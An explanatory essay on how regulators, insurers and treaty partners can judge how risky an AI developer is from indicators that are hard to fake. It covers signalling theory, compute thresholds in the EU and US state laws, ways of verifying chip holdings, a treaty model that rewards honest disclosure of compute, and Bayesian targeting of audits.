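# Inferring how risky an AI developer is from indicators that are hard to fake

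## What is hidden about an AI developer, and what an outsider can observe

An AI developer knows far more about its own safety practices than outsiders do, a situation economists call asymmetric information. Regulators choosing whom to inspect, insurers setting premiums, and governments checking that a treaty partner keeps to agreed limits have to judge a developer by what they can observe, such as how many chips it owns, which audits it accepts, and how much of its own money it puts at stake. An indicator is anything an outsider can observe that is statistically related to something they cannot. Useful indicators are hard for a dangerous developer to fake.

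Two AI developers might publish safety policies in nearly the same words, both promising to test new models for dangerous capabilities before release and to hold a model back if the tests go badly. One intends to keep these promises, while the other wrote its policy because customers and officials expected one, and will drop it when a competitor pulls ahead. A regulator can't tell them apart by reading the policies. Inspectors might be able to, but they are scarce. Suppose, using invented figures, that the regulator oversees 100 developers, of which 80 are safe and 20 are risky, and can audit 20 a year. If it chose at random, it would audit 4 risky developers on average, whereas with perfect knowledge it would audit all 20. An indicator can help by raising the number above 4, up to at most 20.

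### The risk type and its two parts

A developer's risk type is a lasting trait that outsiders cannot see and that affects how much harm the developer is likely to cause. It has two parts. Harm potential is how much damage would follow if the developer's safeguards failed. Care is how willing and able the developer is to take precautions. In the running example, "safe" and "risky" refer to care. Ability matters as much as willingness, so a start-up whose founders worry about misuse but employ nobody who can secure a server is low on care, as is a rich laboratory whose managers overrule a good security team.

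A simple formula connects the two parts:

expected outside harm = probability of failure × size of loss

"Outside" harm is harm to people other than the developer itself. Expected outside harm is E = p(c) × L(k), where the probability of failure p falls as care c rises, and the loss L rises with the capability k of the developer's systems. Suppose a safe developer has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year and a risky one 5% (invented figures again). If a failure at a small, risky firm would cost the public $100 million, the expected harm is $5 million a year. If a failure at a large, safe firm with very capable models would cost $10 billion, the expected harm is $100 million a year. A regulator that looked only at care would go to the small firm first, even though making it as careful as the large one would save an expected $4 million a year, while halving the large firm's failure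 rate would save $50 million.

The formula is a simplification and is rough in places. Capability probably raises the chance of failure as well as its size, since a very capable model is harder to test and more tempting to steal. Care can reduce the loss, for instance if the developer can shut a system down within minutes. An average also hides a small chance of an enormous loss, which is what worries many people most.

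It also has no term for intent. *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay Brundage wrote before the US election of November 2024, lists what outsiders would need to be confident of before calling a developer benign, meaning that it poses no significant danger to third parties. The developer must not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others to cause one, or guard its models so poorly that thieves could use them to cause one. Its statements about testing, safeguards and use must be complete and accurate. It must also have no current plan to do deliberate harm, and any change of plan must be visible early enough for others to act. Nearly all the conditions before that last one concern how careful the developer is, not what it intends. Brundage judged that no pre-release testing in the industry had yet come near this standard.

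The two parts need separate treatment because an indicator may track only one of them. A developer's chip count, for example, is evidence of what it could build, but hardly any evidence of whether it tests what it builds. Insurers face the same difficulty with individual products. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), compares two voice agents that give customers financial advice. Their risks look alike from the outside, but the remaining risk differs enormously if only one has strong output filters and proper human oversight. An underwriter can learn the kind of product from the application form but needs some other tool to find out about the safeguards.

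### Hidden traits and hidden actions

Fryer points out in *The Economics of Regulating AI* that a regulator often cannot observe a developer's true costs, underlying motivations or day-to-day behaviour, and that the developer knows this and behaves strategically. Hidden traits, such as costs and motivations, create what economists call adverse selection, and hidden actions, such as daily behaviour, create moral hazard. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (2025), a paper about AI agents that clients hire for work, uses θ for the agent's type and a for its action, and the same notation would work for developers. The client's inability to observe θ captures adverse selection, and its inability to observe a captures moral hazard.

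*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of how much damage a hidden trait can do. Its example is used cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is good, but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price and the owners of good ones keep them. In Akerlof's model, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Sellers value a car at its quality and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality, so with full information every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides. When buyers can't observe quality, however, only owners whose car is worth less than the price p will sell, and the average quality on offer is p/2. That average car is worth 1.5 × p/2 to a buyer, or three quarters of the price. Because buyers would overpay on average at any price, no cars are sold.

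Akerlof applied this mechanism to health insurance for people over 65, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects it to operate in cover for AI agents too. In the running example, suppose all 100 developers have the same harm potential, so that one failure costs $100 million. An insurer can then expect to pay out $1 million a year for each safe developer and $5 million for each risky one. Because it can't tell them apart, it must charge everyone the average of $1.8 million (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5). A safe developer that knows its own type would be paying nearly twice the expected payout on its cover. As safe developers turn down cover, the premium has to rise towards $5 million, and the insurer may end up covering only the 20 risky developers.

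An example of moral hazard is a developer that passes an audit in March, buys insurance, and in June cuts its testing period from eight weeks to two because a competitor has announced a launch. The developer's character may be the same, but its incentives have changed because the insurer now pays for a failure and nobody is watching the testing. Sorting developers in advance does little to prevent this. Continued monitoring helps more, as does leaving part of any loss with the developer. Indicators are mostly meant to measure traits, because traits last long enough that a good reading in March is still somewhat informative in June. The distinction between traits and actions isn't perfectly sharp, though, because care is a trait that outsiders can observe only through actions.

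All this assumes that the developer knows its own type. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, call it a "bald assumption" that customers know their accident probabilities while insurance companies do not. The assumption seems even weaker for AI, because a driver has years of driving to judge from, while the developer of a new kind of model has no record of catastrophes. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from the insurance of nuclear power, argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, just as the winner of an auction tends to be whoever most overvalued the prize. If this is right, a developer can answer every question honestly and still mislead. Any scheme that relies on developers acting on what they know about themselves will sort them by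 how risky they believe they are, and they may be wrong. A chip count or an auditor's test result is less exposed to this error because it doesn't depend on the developer's opinion of itself.

### Signals, indices and fakeability

A careful developer has good reason to distinguish itself from the rest. Akerlof observed that as long as outsiders judge by the average, the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group whose average improves, and only slightly to the seller who supplied it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studied one way to address this problem. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see the education that the applicant spent money and effort to acquire. In signalling, the informed party moves first and takes a step that requires such spending or effort to show its type. The step is informative only if it requires less money or effort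 from the better type.

Rothschild and Stiglitz studied the reverse order, called screening, in which the uninformed party moves first and offers options from which each type picks a different one. The Nobel Prize announcement that honoured Akerlof and Stiglitz gives the example of an insurer that offers much lower premiums to customers who accept a higher deductible, the part of a loss they pay themselves. An outcome is called separating if the types behave differently, so that behaviour reveals type, and pooling if they behave alike, as the two developers with matching safety policies do, so that behaviour reveals nothing.

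The political scientist Robert Jervis studied how states read each other's intentions, and in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) he separated signals from indices. As Snyder summarizes the distinction in *Robert Jervis*, signals are evidence about intentions that is easy to fake, while indices are "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake". Spence borrowed both terms but defined them differently. He called an attribute an index if a person cannot alter it at will, such as age, and a signal if a person can, such as education.

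The two definitions classify AI chips differently. Chips are a signal in Spence's sense because a developer can buy and sell them, but they look like an index in Jervis's sense because nobody trains a very large model without a great many of them. An outsider needs a slightly different test, which is whether the developer can change the indicator without changing its risk type. If it can, the indicator is manipulable. A developer that sells half its chips and can then train less has lowered its harm potential, but one that moves them to a foreign subsidiary has lowered only the number of chips an outsider observes.

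An index is only something that observers believe is hard to manipulate, so they can disagree about what counts as one. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) gives the example of an official who thinks that governments in trouble at home start conflicts abroad. That official will treat social unrest in a rival country as an index of aggressive intent, since the rival is unlikely to stage it, but a colleague who rejects the theory will not see it as evidence. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on American assessments of the Soviet Union under Carter and Reagan and British assessments of Nazi Germany. The cases best fitted the view that leaders rely on their own expectations and on vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings, and sometimes overlook costly signals, while intelligence agencies rely on the weapons inventories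 they are used to counting. She did not ask which of them judged correctly. Observers of AI developers could split in the same way, with an agency that keeps a chip register seeing danger wherever there are chips and a minister feeling reassured after meeting the chief executive.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) is an early attempt to apply signalling theory to AI developers. It counts as a possible signal any visible output or action that carries information about a company, whether or not the company meant to send one. It also considers two agents who make the same ethical commitments, only one of them sincerely, and concludes that outsiders cannot tell them apart because intentions cannot be detected. Even when the people who draft a company's AI principles are sincere, the principles may be useless for predicting what the company will do if nothing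 inside the company or its market makes it follow them.

An outsider can look for signals with low fakeability. Rosenstock defines a signal's fakeability by how difficult it is to send the signal successfully without performing the action that goes with it. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it is agile, because a sluggish gazelle could not leap as high. Poisonous frogs advertise with bright colours, but some harmless frogs have the same colours. Even a fakeable signal can be reliable if sending it carries a burden that honest senders can bear. Rosenstock cites an earlier model, written with Cailin O'Connor, in which players who break off cooperation can apologise. Cooperation survived false apologies whether apologies were hard to fake or merely burdensome, but only if the same players met often enough. Rosenstock's 2023 paper is a conceptual framework and does not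 measure which developers' signals are hard to fake.

### Three questions to ask of an indicator

These ideas lead to three questions about any indicator. Does it correlate with the developer's risk type, and with which part of that type? Can an outsider check it? How much would the wrong type of developer have to give up to have it? A poor answer to any one of these can make an indicator worthless, even if the other answers are good. The table applies the questions to four candidate indicators. The last, a posted bond, is money that a developer deposits in advance and loses if its systems cause specified harm.

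| Indicator | Does it go with the risk type? | Can an outsider check it? | What would it cost the wrong type to have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | Weakly, with care | The text, yes; whether staff follow it, seldom | Next to nothing |
| Outside audit | With care, at the time of the audit | Yes, if the auditor is independent and sees the right model | The price of repairing faults, or of hiding them |
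| Compute holdings | With harm potential; hardly with care | In part, since chips and data centres are physical things | To look small, a developer must give up computing power or conceal it |
| Posted bond | With care, if the developer knows its own type | Yes, because someone else holds the money | A higher chance of losing the deposit, but never more than the deposit |

The published policy is the weakest indicator, partly because its wording is loose. Rosenstock remarks that a dishonest trader gets away with more when the unit is a "bushel" than when it is a kilogram. The phrase "appropriate safeguards" is imprecise in the same way. A policy that named the tests, the pass marks and the person who can stop a release would be easier to compare with what the developer later does.

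An audit is a greater burden for a careless developer, which has faults to repair or hide. It can hide them by choosing which model to show outside auditors, a deception that Brundage mentions. He proposes paying whistleblowers who report such deception, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for tips about fraud.

The bond looks the most attractive on paper. With the failure rates used above, a safe developer that deposits $100 million expects to lose $1 million a year, and a risky one $5 million. But a developer can deposit only money that it has or can raise. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* describes developers as partly judgment-proof, meaning that a court could award more against them than they could pay. A bond has the same limit, since $100 million would cover only one per cent of a $10 billion loss. A bond also cannot distinguish a safe developer from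 one that wrongly thinks it is safe, because both will post it equally readily.

The third question is reversed for compute holdings. The worry with a policy, an audit or a bond is that a risky developer will acquire one to look safe, whereas with chips it is that a developer with great potential for harm will appear to have few. Brundage sees AI's need for trackable inputs as a point in favour of oversight, but notes that an obvious way to evade it is to build a secret data centre from black-market chips. He argues that unless governments can rule out large hidden projects, large organisations will remain under suspicion even after showing that some of their projects are harmless.

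## Compute holdings as an indicator: what they show and how they are verified

"A developer with a lot of compute" can mean one that owns many AI chips, rents many, has trained a very large model, or runs its models for many users. A regulator learns something different from each.

A developer's compute holdings are the chips it owns and the chips it rents, measured by their capacity in operations per second. The owner and the user of a chip are often different firms. A cloud company may own several hundred thousand chips and let its customers use most of them, while a leading laboratory may rent nearly everything it uses, so a register of owners alone would attribute the laboratory's capacity to the cloud company. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is the same whether many chips do the work in a month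 or a few do it in two years. Inference compute, which is used to run finished models, has no natural end point because it grows with every question a user asks.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a simple conversion from capacity to training compute. An A100, an older Nvidia chip with a rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second, carries out about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. More generally:

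training compute = number of chips × operations a second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they run below their rated speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed they reach in practice. A developer with 100,000 H100s (the A100's successor), each rated at about 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% utilisation, can perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 3 days and 10^26 in about 29 days. A developer with 5,000 of the same chips would need about 58 days for 10^25 and 19 months for 10^26. Holdings therefore limit how much training a developer can do in a given time, but they don't show that it trained anything, because it could have used the same chips to answer customers' queries.

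The formula is hard to apply to a real model because developers restart failed runs, abandon some branches and train on text generated by other models, and nobody has settled which of these operations count. Heim and Koessler recommend following the guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and think the exact method matters little while the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) objects to the Forum's advice to leave out recomputed operations and discarded branches, because developers could then hide large parts of their work from regulators. Heim and Koessler seem right for a coarse filter, since a 20% error equals only about seven weeks of growth, but a treaty that penalized each misreported unit would need the stricter rule.

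### Why regulators turned to compute

Heim and Koessler argue for using compute largely because it is easy to measure. A developer can easily calculate training compute, and can estimate it before training starts, whereas a test of dangerous capabilities needs a finished or nearly finished model. Cloud providers can confirm it without seeing a customer's code or data. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so rules based on compute mostly leave small firms alone. They estimate that the chip time for a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $70 million, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they call rather optimistic. At the 40% utilisation used above, the same price gives about $125 million.

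Compute is also hard to manipulate, because a developer that cuts training compute while using the same methods generally gets a weaker and less dangerous model.

Compute is linked to risk in three steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss (its average prediction error) in a regular way that researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. None of these relationships is exact. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear in jumps. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. If each step had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) and nothing else connected these quantities, compute and risk would have a correlation of 0.8³, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk"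 and want regulators to use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny.

When Heim and Koessler wrote, Executive Order 14110 required US developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed, so it covered holdings as well as training. The US government has since revoked the order. Ansari (2026) surveys the regimes that use compute thresholds in *Beyond Training* and finds that all of them tie their duties to training compute and none to inference.

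Capability depends less than it did on pre-training, the first long training run. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, because later refinement, called post-training, usually added about 1% to the operations and at most about 14% in the cases they knew, apart from one small robotics model. But they accepted that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason before answering, and which did better the longer it had to think. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry estimates that post-training had come to use 10 to 20% of a model's training compute. Ansari suggests that a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP of training may need only 10^24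 if the system reasons at length or tries many answers at inference.

These changes weaken training compute as an indicator more than they weaken compute holdings. A developer that moves its effort from training to inference still needs chips, and a count of its chips covers both uses. But neither measure would detect a capable model small enough to run on consumer hardware.

### What current laws infer from compute

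The European Union and three American states now use training compute to decide which developers owe extra duties.

| Law | Compute threshold for a model | Size test for the firm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, for the heavier duties | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect January 2027 |
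| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, for the heavier duties | Signed July 2026, takes effect January 2027 |

The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that California took its higher threshold from the rescinded executive order. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, every developer above California's compute threshold must publish a transparency report before it deploys a frontier model, but only those that also exceed the revenue threshold must publish a yearly framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks.

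New York first defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute. The final version replaces this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Illinois uses the same revenue and compute thresholds. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the Illinois compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and California's also includes later modifications. Legislators therefore did not follow Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training, and their decision looks wise given how much post-training has grown.

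All four laws use compute to infer a developer's potential for harm, not how careful it is. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". The resulting documents do not necessarily measure that care either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analysing an earlier version of the bill, observed that it set no particular standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain themselves. Illinois comes closest to measuring care, because it requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The auditor examines the conduct of developers selected by the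 compute threshold.

A filter of this kind can be valuable even if compute and care are unrelated. Suppose that 10 of the 100 developers in the running example are above the threshold, and that 8 of them are safe and 2 risky, the same mix as in the whole group. Suppose too that a failure costs the public $10 billion at any of these 10 and $100 million at any of the other 90 (these figures are invented, like the failure rates of 1% and 5%). The 10 large developers then account for $1.8 billion of expected harm a year and the other 90 for $162 million. A regulator that audited only the 10 would find just 2 risky developers, but its audits would cover the developers responsible for 92% of the expected harm.

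### Triggers based on the firm

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models. Their sample rule applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past year, or plans to spend that much this year.

Some of their reasons concern how hard it is to define training compute. They ask whether it includes the operations used to produce synthetic training data, whether failed experiments count, and how to count it when deployed models keep learning. They also imagine a model above the threshold that discovers a better design, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. Each question has several defensible answers, and different states may choose different ones. Developers would also have an incentive to stay just under the resulting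 threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's deeper reason is that much of the danger doesn't come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to vet new staff, or quietly abolish a committee that was supposed to stop reckless releases. It might also own a powerful agent without sensitive biological knowledge and a weaker model with it, which could be more dangerous together than either is alone. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous, and contrast both with drug makers, whose products do not usually change after they leave the factory.

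They consider two objections. The first is that a developer might divide its spending among several companies to stay below the spending threshold. They reply that courts and regulators have long experience of treating connected companies as one, and that there are few frontier firms to watch. The second is that dangerous capabilities will spread to firms well behind the frontier, and they admit that they have no very good solution to this.

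Defenders of compute thresholds argue that they keep regulation proportionate. In a commentary on a state policy report, the Institute for Law & AI accepts that nothing dramatic happens at any particular number and that legislators will have to update the numbers, but argues that thresholds help keep rules narrow. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which appeared before the Carnegie paper, calls them the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. A firm-based trigger can also keep rules narrow, so this argument only partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan.

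A better reason to track chips rather than spending is that chips are easier to verify. A foreign government can't examine a firm's spending the way a domestic tax authority can, so it would have to trust the firm's own accounts, whereas a supplier, a landlord or an inspector can count chips. Spending is also hard to define, since someone must decide which salaries and experiments belong to "covered" research. A revenue test, which the three states chose, would class a heavily funded developer with no sales as small. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard a mixed trigger as a sensible intermediate step, and the state laws resemble one, with a compute threshold for the model, a revenue threshold for the firm and some duties that cover the firm's conduct as a whole. That seems adequate for a domestic regulator, though a treaty partner would probably still want to count chips.

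### Does more compute go with more care?

If large holders of compute were reliably more careful than other developers, or reliably less careful, a chip count would be evidence about both parts of the risk type. There are respectable arguments for both possibilities.

A developer with a great deal of compute has more to lose, because it owns assets that a court could take and has customers who could leave. It can also afford precautions more easily. A testing team that costs $20 million a year (an invented figure) equals a fifth of the compute budget of a firm that spends $100 million on chips, but only 1% of that of a firm that spends $2 billion. Officials and journalists also pay attention to huge data centres, so a large developer is more likely to get caught if it is careless.

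However, the developers with the most compute are often the ones racing each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even well-meaning developers face competitive pressure to neglect risks that fall on others, and cites press reports of leading companies missing safety commitments and rushing releases. (Such reports can't show that smaller firms behave better, since fewer reporters cover them.) Sunk investment adds to the pressure, because 100,000 chips at $1.80 an hour each cost $4.3 million a day whether or not the new model is on sale, and the investors who paid for them expect revenue. The reward for winning may also grow with scale, while limited liability caps what the developer can lose. There may be a selection effect too, if the firms that most underestimate the danger are the most willing to buy chips.

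A small model shows what the disagreement turns on. Let a developer's yearly probability of failure be e^(−c), so that each extra unit of care c cuts it by the same proportion. A failure costs the developer itself D, and a unit of care costs it m, including the revenue it loses through delay. It chooses c to minimise

e^(−c) × D + m × c

The minimum is where e^(−c) × D = m, so the developer accepts a failure probability of m/D. More compute raises both D and m, and care increases only if D rises proportionally more than m. If D is $1 billion and m is $10 million, the failure probability is 1%. With ten times the compute, D might rise to $5 billion. If m rises to $30 million, the probability falls to 0.6%, but if a tight race raises m to $80 million, the probability rises to 1.6%. These figures are invented, and the theory does not show which outcome is more likely.

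Theory therefore doesn't settle whether the probability of harm rises or falls with compute, and only data on actual developers could. Even if it falls, the public may be worse off. For example, if the loss to outsiders rises tenfold with compute while its probability falls from 1% to 0.6%, the expected loss to outsiders is six times as large.

### Checking how much compute a developer has

Developers could report their own holdings, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting, which recent rules in several jurisdictions rely on, does not replace outside verification. Baker and colleagues divide outside verification into checking that declared uses of compute are what the developer claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. A method that works very well for declared chips can be nearly useless for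 undeclared ones.

Sales and ownership records are the natural place to begin because about 90% of the most advanced AI chips come from a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, according to the United Nations paper. Records from makers and dealers can show how many chips exist and who first bought them, but not who is using them now. For rented chips, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that cloud companies identify their customers as banks do, which would link the chips to the developer using them. Records also miss illegal resale. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. If those chips were as fast as H100s and all in one place, they could complete a 10^26 run in about a month. Records are the most usable evidence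 in 2026 because the United States already runs export controls on AI chips, but the smuggling estimate suggests that a treaty partner could not rely on them alone.

Power use provides a check on the records because chips need electricity to run. Suppose, for illustration, that a site draws 140 megawatts and each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needs 1.4 kilowatts. The site would then have about 100,000 chips running. If the power reading is only accurate to within 10%, and each chip's total could be between 1.2 and 1.6 kilowatts, the true number could be as low as 79,000 or as high as 128,000. A power reading can support a claim about a site's size, but it is weak evidence of who is using the chips or whether they are training a model or running one.

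Satellite images can show a large building, its cooling plant and its power lines, but not what is in the racks. Baker and colleagues treat such images as a supplement to stronger methods. Meters inside a data centre would be more precise. In their design, sensors would estimate a site's total computation, and physically secured chips would repeat parts of the declared work to check that it is reproducible and adds up to that total. A gap between the declared work and the total would suggest undeclared work. Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical problems with this design, and someone would still have to build and install the sensors. In 2026, an outsider can make rough estimates from photographs and utility data, but the meters that could support an exact count are still at the research stage.

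Inspection is the most reliable way to count chips at a declared site, and inspectors can check a sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips on a developer's list of 100,000 were missing, a random check of 300 would find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). Inspectors could also confirm that the machines are of the declared type, but they would learn little about what the chips did last month and nothing about undeclared sites. A refusal to allow inspection can still be informative. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation regimes may presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, and an AI agreement could adopt the same rule.

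Physical inspection uses ordinary tools, so it is probably limited more by political permission to enter sites than by engineering. IAPS proposes that importers of high-value chips hire accredited auditors to look for diverted goods on site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places physical inspection at the core of a treaty system, along with on-chip meters that would count operations, and concludes that a multilateral treaty would depend on the least mature mechanisms it surveys.

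Location checks would let a chip report roughly where it is. They would reveal, without a site visit, when a chip sold to a buyer in one country had been diverted to another. In May 2025 members of both houses of the US Congress introduced bills, each called the Chip Security Act, that would require export-controlled chips to contain such a mechanism. An analysis from Fudan University describes the bills and raises the concern that research institutions in Europe and Asia could also be monitored. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* regards location tracking as suited to agreements between two states that do not fully trust each other, such as the United States and China. A location check does not establish who is using the chip or for what. The method is closer to being ready for use than counting operations on the chip, but its value would depend on how many existing chips lack the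 mechanism and how well it withstands a state determined to defeat it.

People may know things that no instrument records. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work among their six layers of verification, and judge that these three could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. How well they would work cannot be known in advance, because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. The other three layers, which use features of the chip, taps on the network between chips, or sensors, will probably remain open to circumvention until more research is done. Unlike a chip count, employees' reports can also provide evidence of how careful a developer is, since employees can report skipped safety tests as well as an extra data centre.

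### A treaty that rewards honest reports

Since outsiders can't check everything, a treaty might try to give countries an incentive to be honest. *US-China AI compute disclosure* (2026), a master's thesis from the Athens University of Economics and Business, models such an agreement. In the model, each country knows its own compute but not the other's, either could walk away and race, and audits are imperfect.

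Under the proposed treaty, each country pays a levy τ on every unit of compute it reports and a penalty κ on every unit by which an audit finds its report wrong. The audit strength q is the chance that an audit reveals the exact amount of compute instead of a noisy estimate. Each country also receives a payment s, which doesn't depend on its report, to make joining worthwhile.

The occasional perfect audit matters more than one might expect. If every audit has random error, equally likely to be too high or too low, a very small lie disappears in the noise and hardly changes the expected penalty. With probability q of a perfect reading, even a lie of one unit adds κ × q to the expected penalty. A country will then report truthfully if

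|B′(x) − βK p′(y) − τ| ≤ κq

Here x is the country's own compute and y is the total for both countries. B′(x) is the benefit to the country of one more unit. The term βK p′(y) is the extra expected loss from catastrophe due to that unit, where K is the size of the loss, β is the weight the country gives it, and p′(y) is the increase in the probability of failure. The left side is therefore the gap between what another unit is worth to the country and the levy on it. A country tells the truth when the most it could gain by misstating a unit is no more than the expected penalty.

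As an invented example, suppose that a unit brings a benefit of 10 and an expected loss of 3. Its net worth is 7, which is 2 more than the levy of 5. A penalty of 20 with a 5% chance of a perfect audit gives an expected penalty of only 1, so the country misreports. The treaty could double the chance of an audit to 10%, or it could raise the levy to 6, which halves the gap and makes the 5% chance sufficient. A well-chosen levy can thus replace some inspection, which is useful when inspection is difficult. But the levy has to suit both countries, and each has reason to misstate what compute is worth to it.

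The thesis tests the scheme in repeated simulations with randomly drawn values. The treaty lowers the modelled risk of an existential collapse by 26% in relative terms, so a risk of 10% would become 7.4%. When countries choose how much compute to build in response to the treaty, a better-aimed levy and a higher expected penalty reduce the total. With a subsidy worth about $10 billion, both countries report truthfully and prefer the treaty to staying outside it in 90% of the runs.

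These results show that such a treaty is possible under the thesis's assumptions, but they are weak evidence about what a real one would achieve. The thesis assumes how large the benefits of compute are, how much harm a catastrophe would do and how risk rises with compute. It also assumes a perfect audit, which existing verification methods cannot yet guarantee, and that a great power would be willing to pay the penalty after losing the dispute. The probability of failure in the model depends only on the total amount of compute, so a country that tests its systems thoroughly adds as much danger per chip as one that doesn't test them at all.

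## Turning an indicator into a probability, and testing it on real developers

After verifying an indicator, a regulator still has to work out how much the indicator should change its opinion of a developer. In the running example, 80 developers are safe and 20 are risky. Suppose 90% of the safe ones and 30% of the risky ones have some indicator (these figures are invented too). The likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the indicator is among safe developers as among risky ones, is 90/30, or 3.

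| | Safe | Risky | Total | Share that is risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the indicator | 72 | 6 | 78 | 7.7% |
| Lacks the indicator | 8 | 14 | 22 | 63.6% |
| All developers | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |

Before looking at the indicator, the regulator should give any developer a 20% chance of being risky. Afterwards the figure is 7.7% or 63.6%. This is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

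odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds that a developer is safe start at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. If the developer has the indicator, the odds rise to 12 to 1, so one such developer in 13 is risky. 10% of safe developers and 70% of risky ones lack the indicator, so its absence multiplies the odds by 10/70, or 1/7, and they fall to 4 to 7. In this example, the indicator's absence is much stronger evidence than its presence.

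If the regulator uses its 20 audits on developers that lack the indicator, it finds an average of 20 × 14/22, or about 12.7, risky developers, compared with 4 if it chose developers at random. About 7 of the targeted audits still go to safe developers, and the regulator audits none of the 6 risky developers that have the indicator.

The likelihood ratio alone doesn't show how useful an indicator is for choosing whom to audit. Suppose that only 30% of safe developers and 10% of risky ones have a very demanding certificate. The ratio is again 3, and a developer with the certificate again has a 7.7% chance of being risky (2 of 26). But 18 of the 74 developers without it are risky, so 20 audits among those 74 would find only 4.9 risky developers on average. A regulator choosing whom to audit therefore wants an indicator that nearly every safe developer has.

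An insurer can set premiums from the same table. With the earlier failure rates of 1% and 5% and a loss of $100 million, it expects to pay out $1.3 million a year for a developer that has the indicator and $3.5 million for one that lacks it. Before, it had to charge every developer $1.8 million. Most safe developers therefore have less reason to drop their cover, although the 8 safe ones without the indicator pay nearly twice as much as before.

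These probabilities concern care alone, so a regulator still has to weigh them against each developer's harm potential before it chooses whom to audit.

### How the starting share changes the answer

The same indicator gives very different probabilities if the share of risky developers is different to begin with.

| Risky developers among the 100 | Chance of being risky, with the indicator | Chance of being risky, without it | Risky developers found by 20 random audits | Found by 20 targeted audits |
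|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7% | 26.9% | 1 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 7.7% | 63.6% | 4 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 25% | 87.5% | 10 | 17.5 |
| 80 | 57.1% | 96.6% | 16 | 19.3 |

(With 5 risky developers, only 13 lack the indicator, so the last 7 targeted audits go to developers that have it.)

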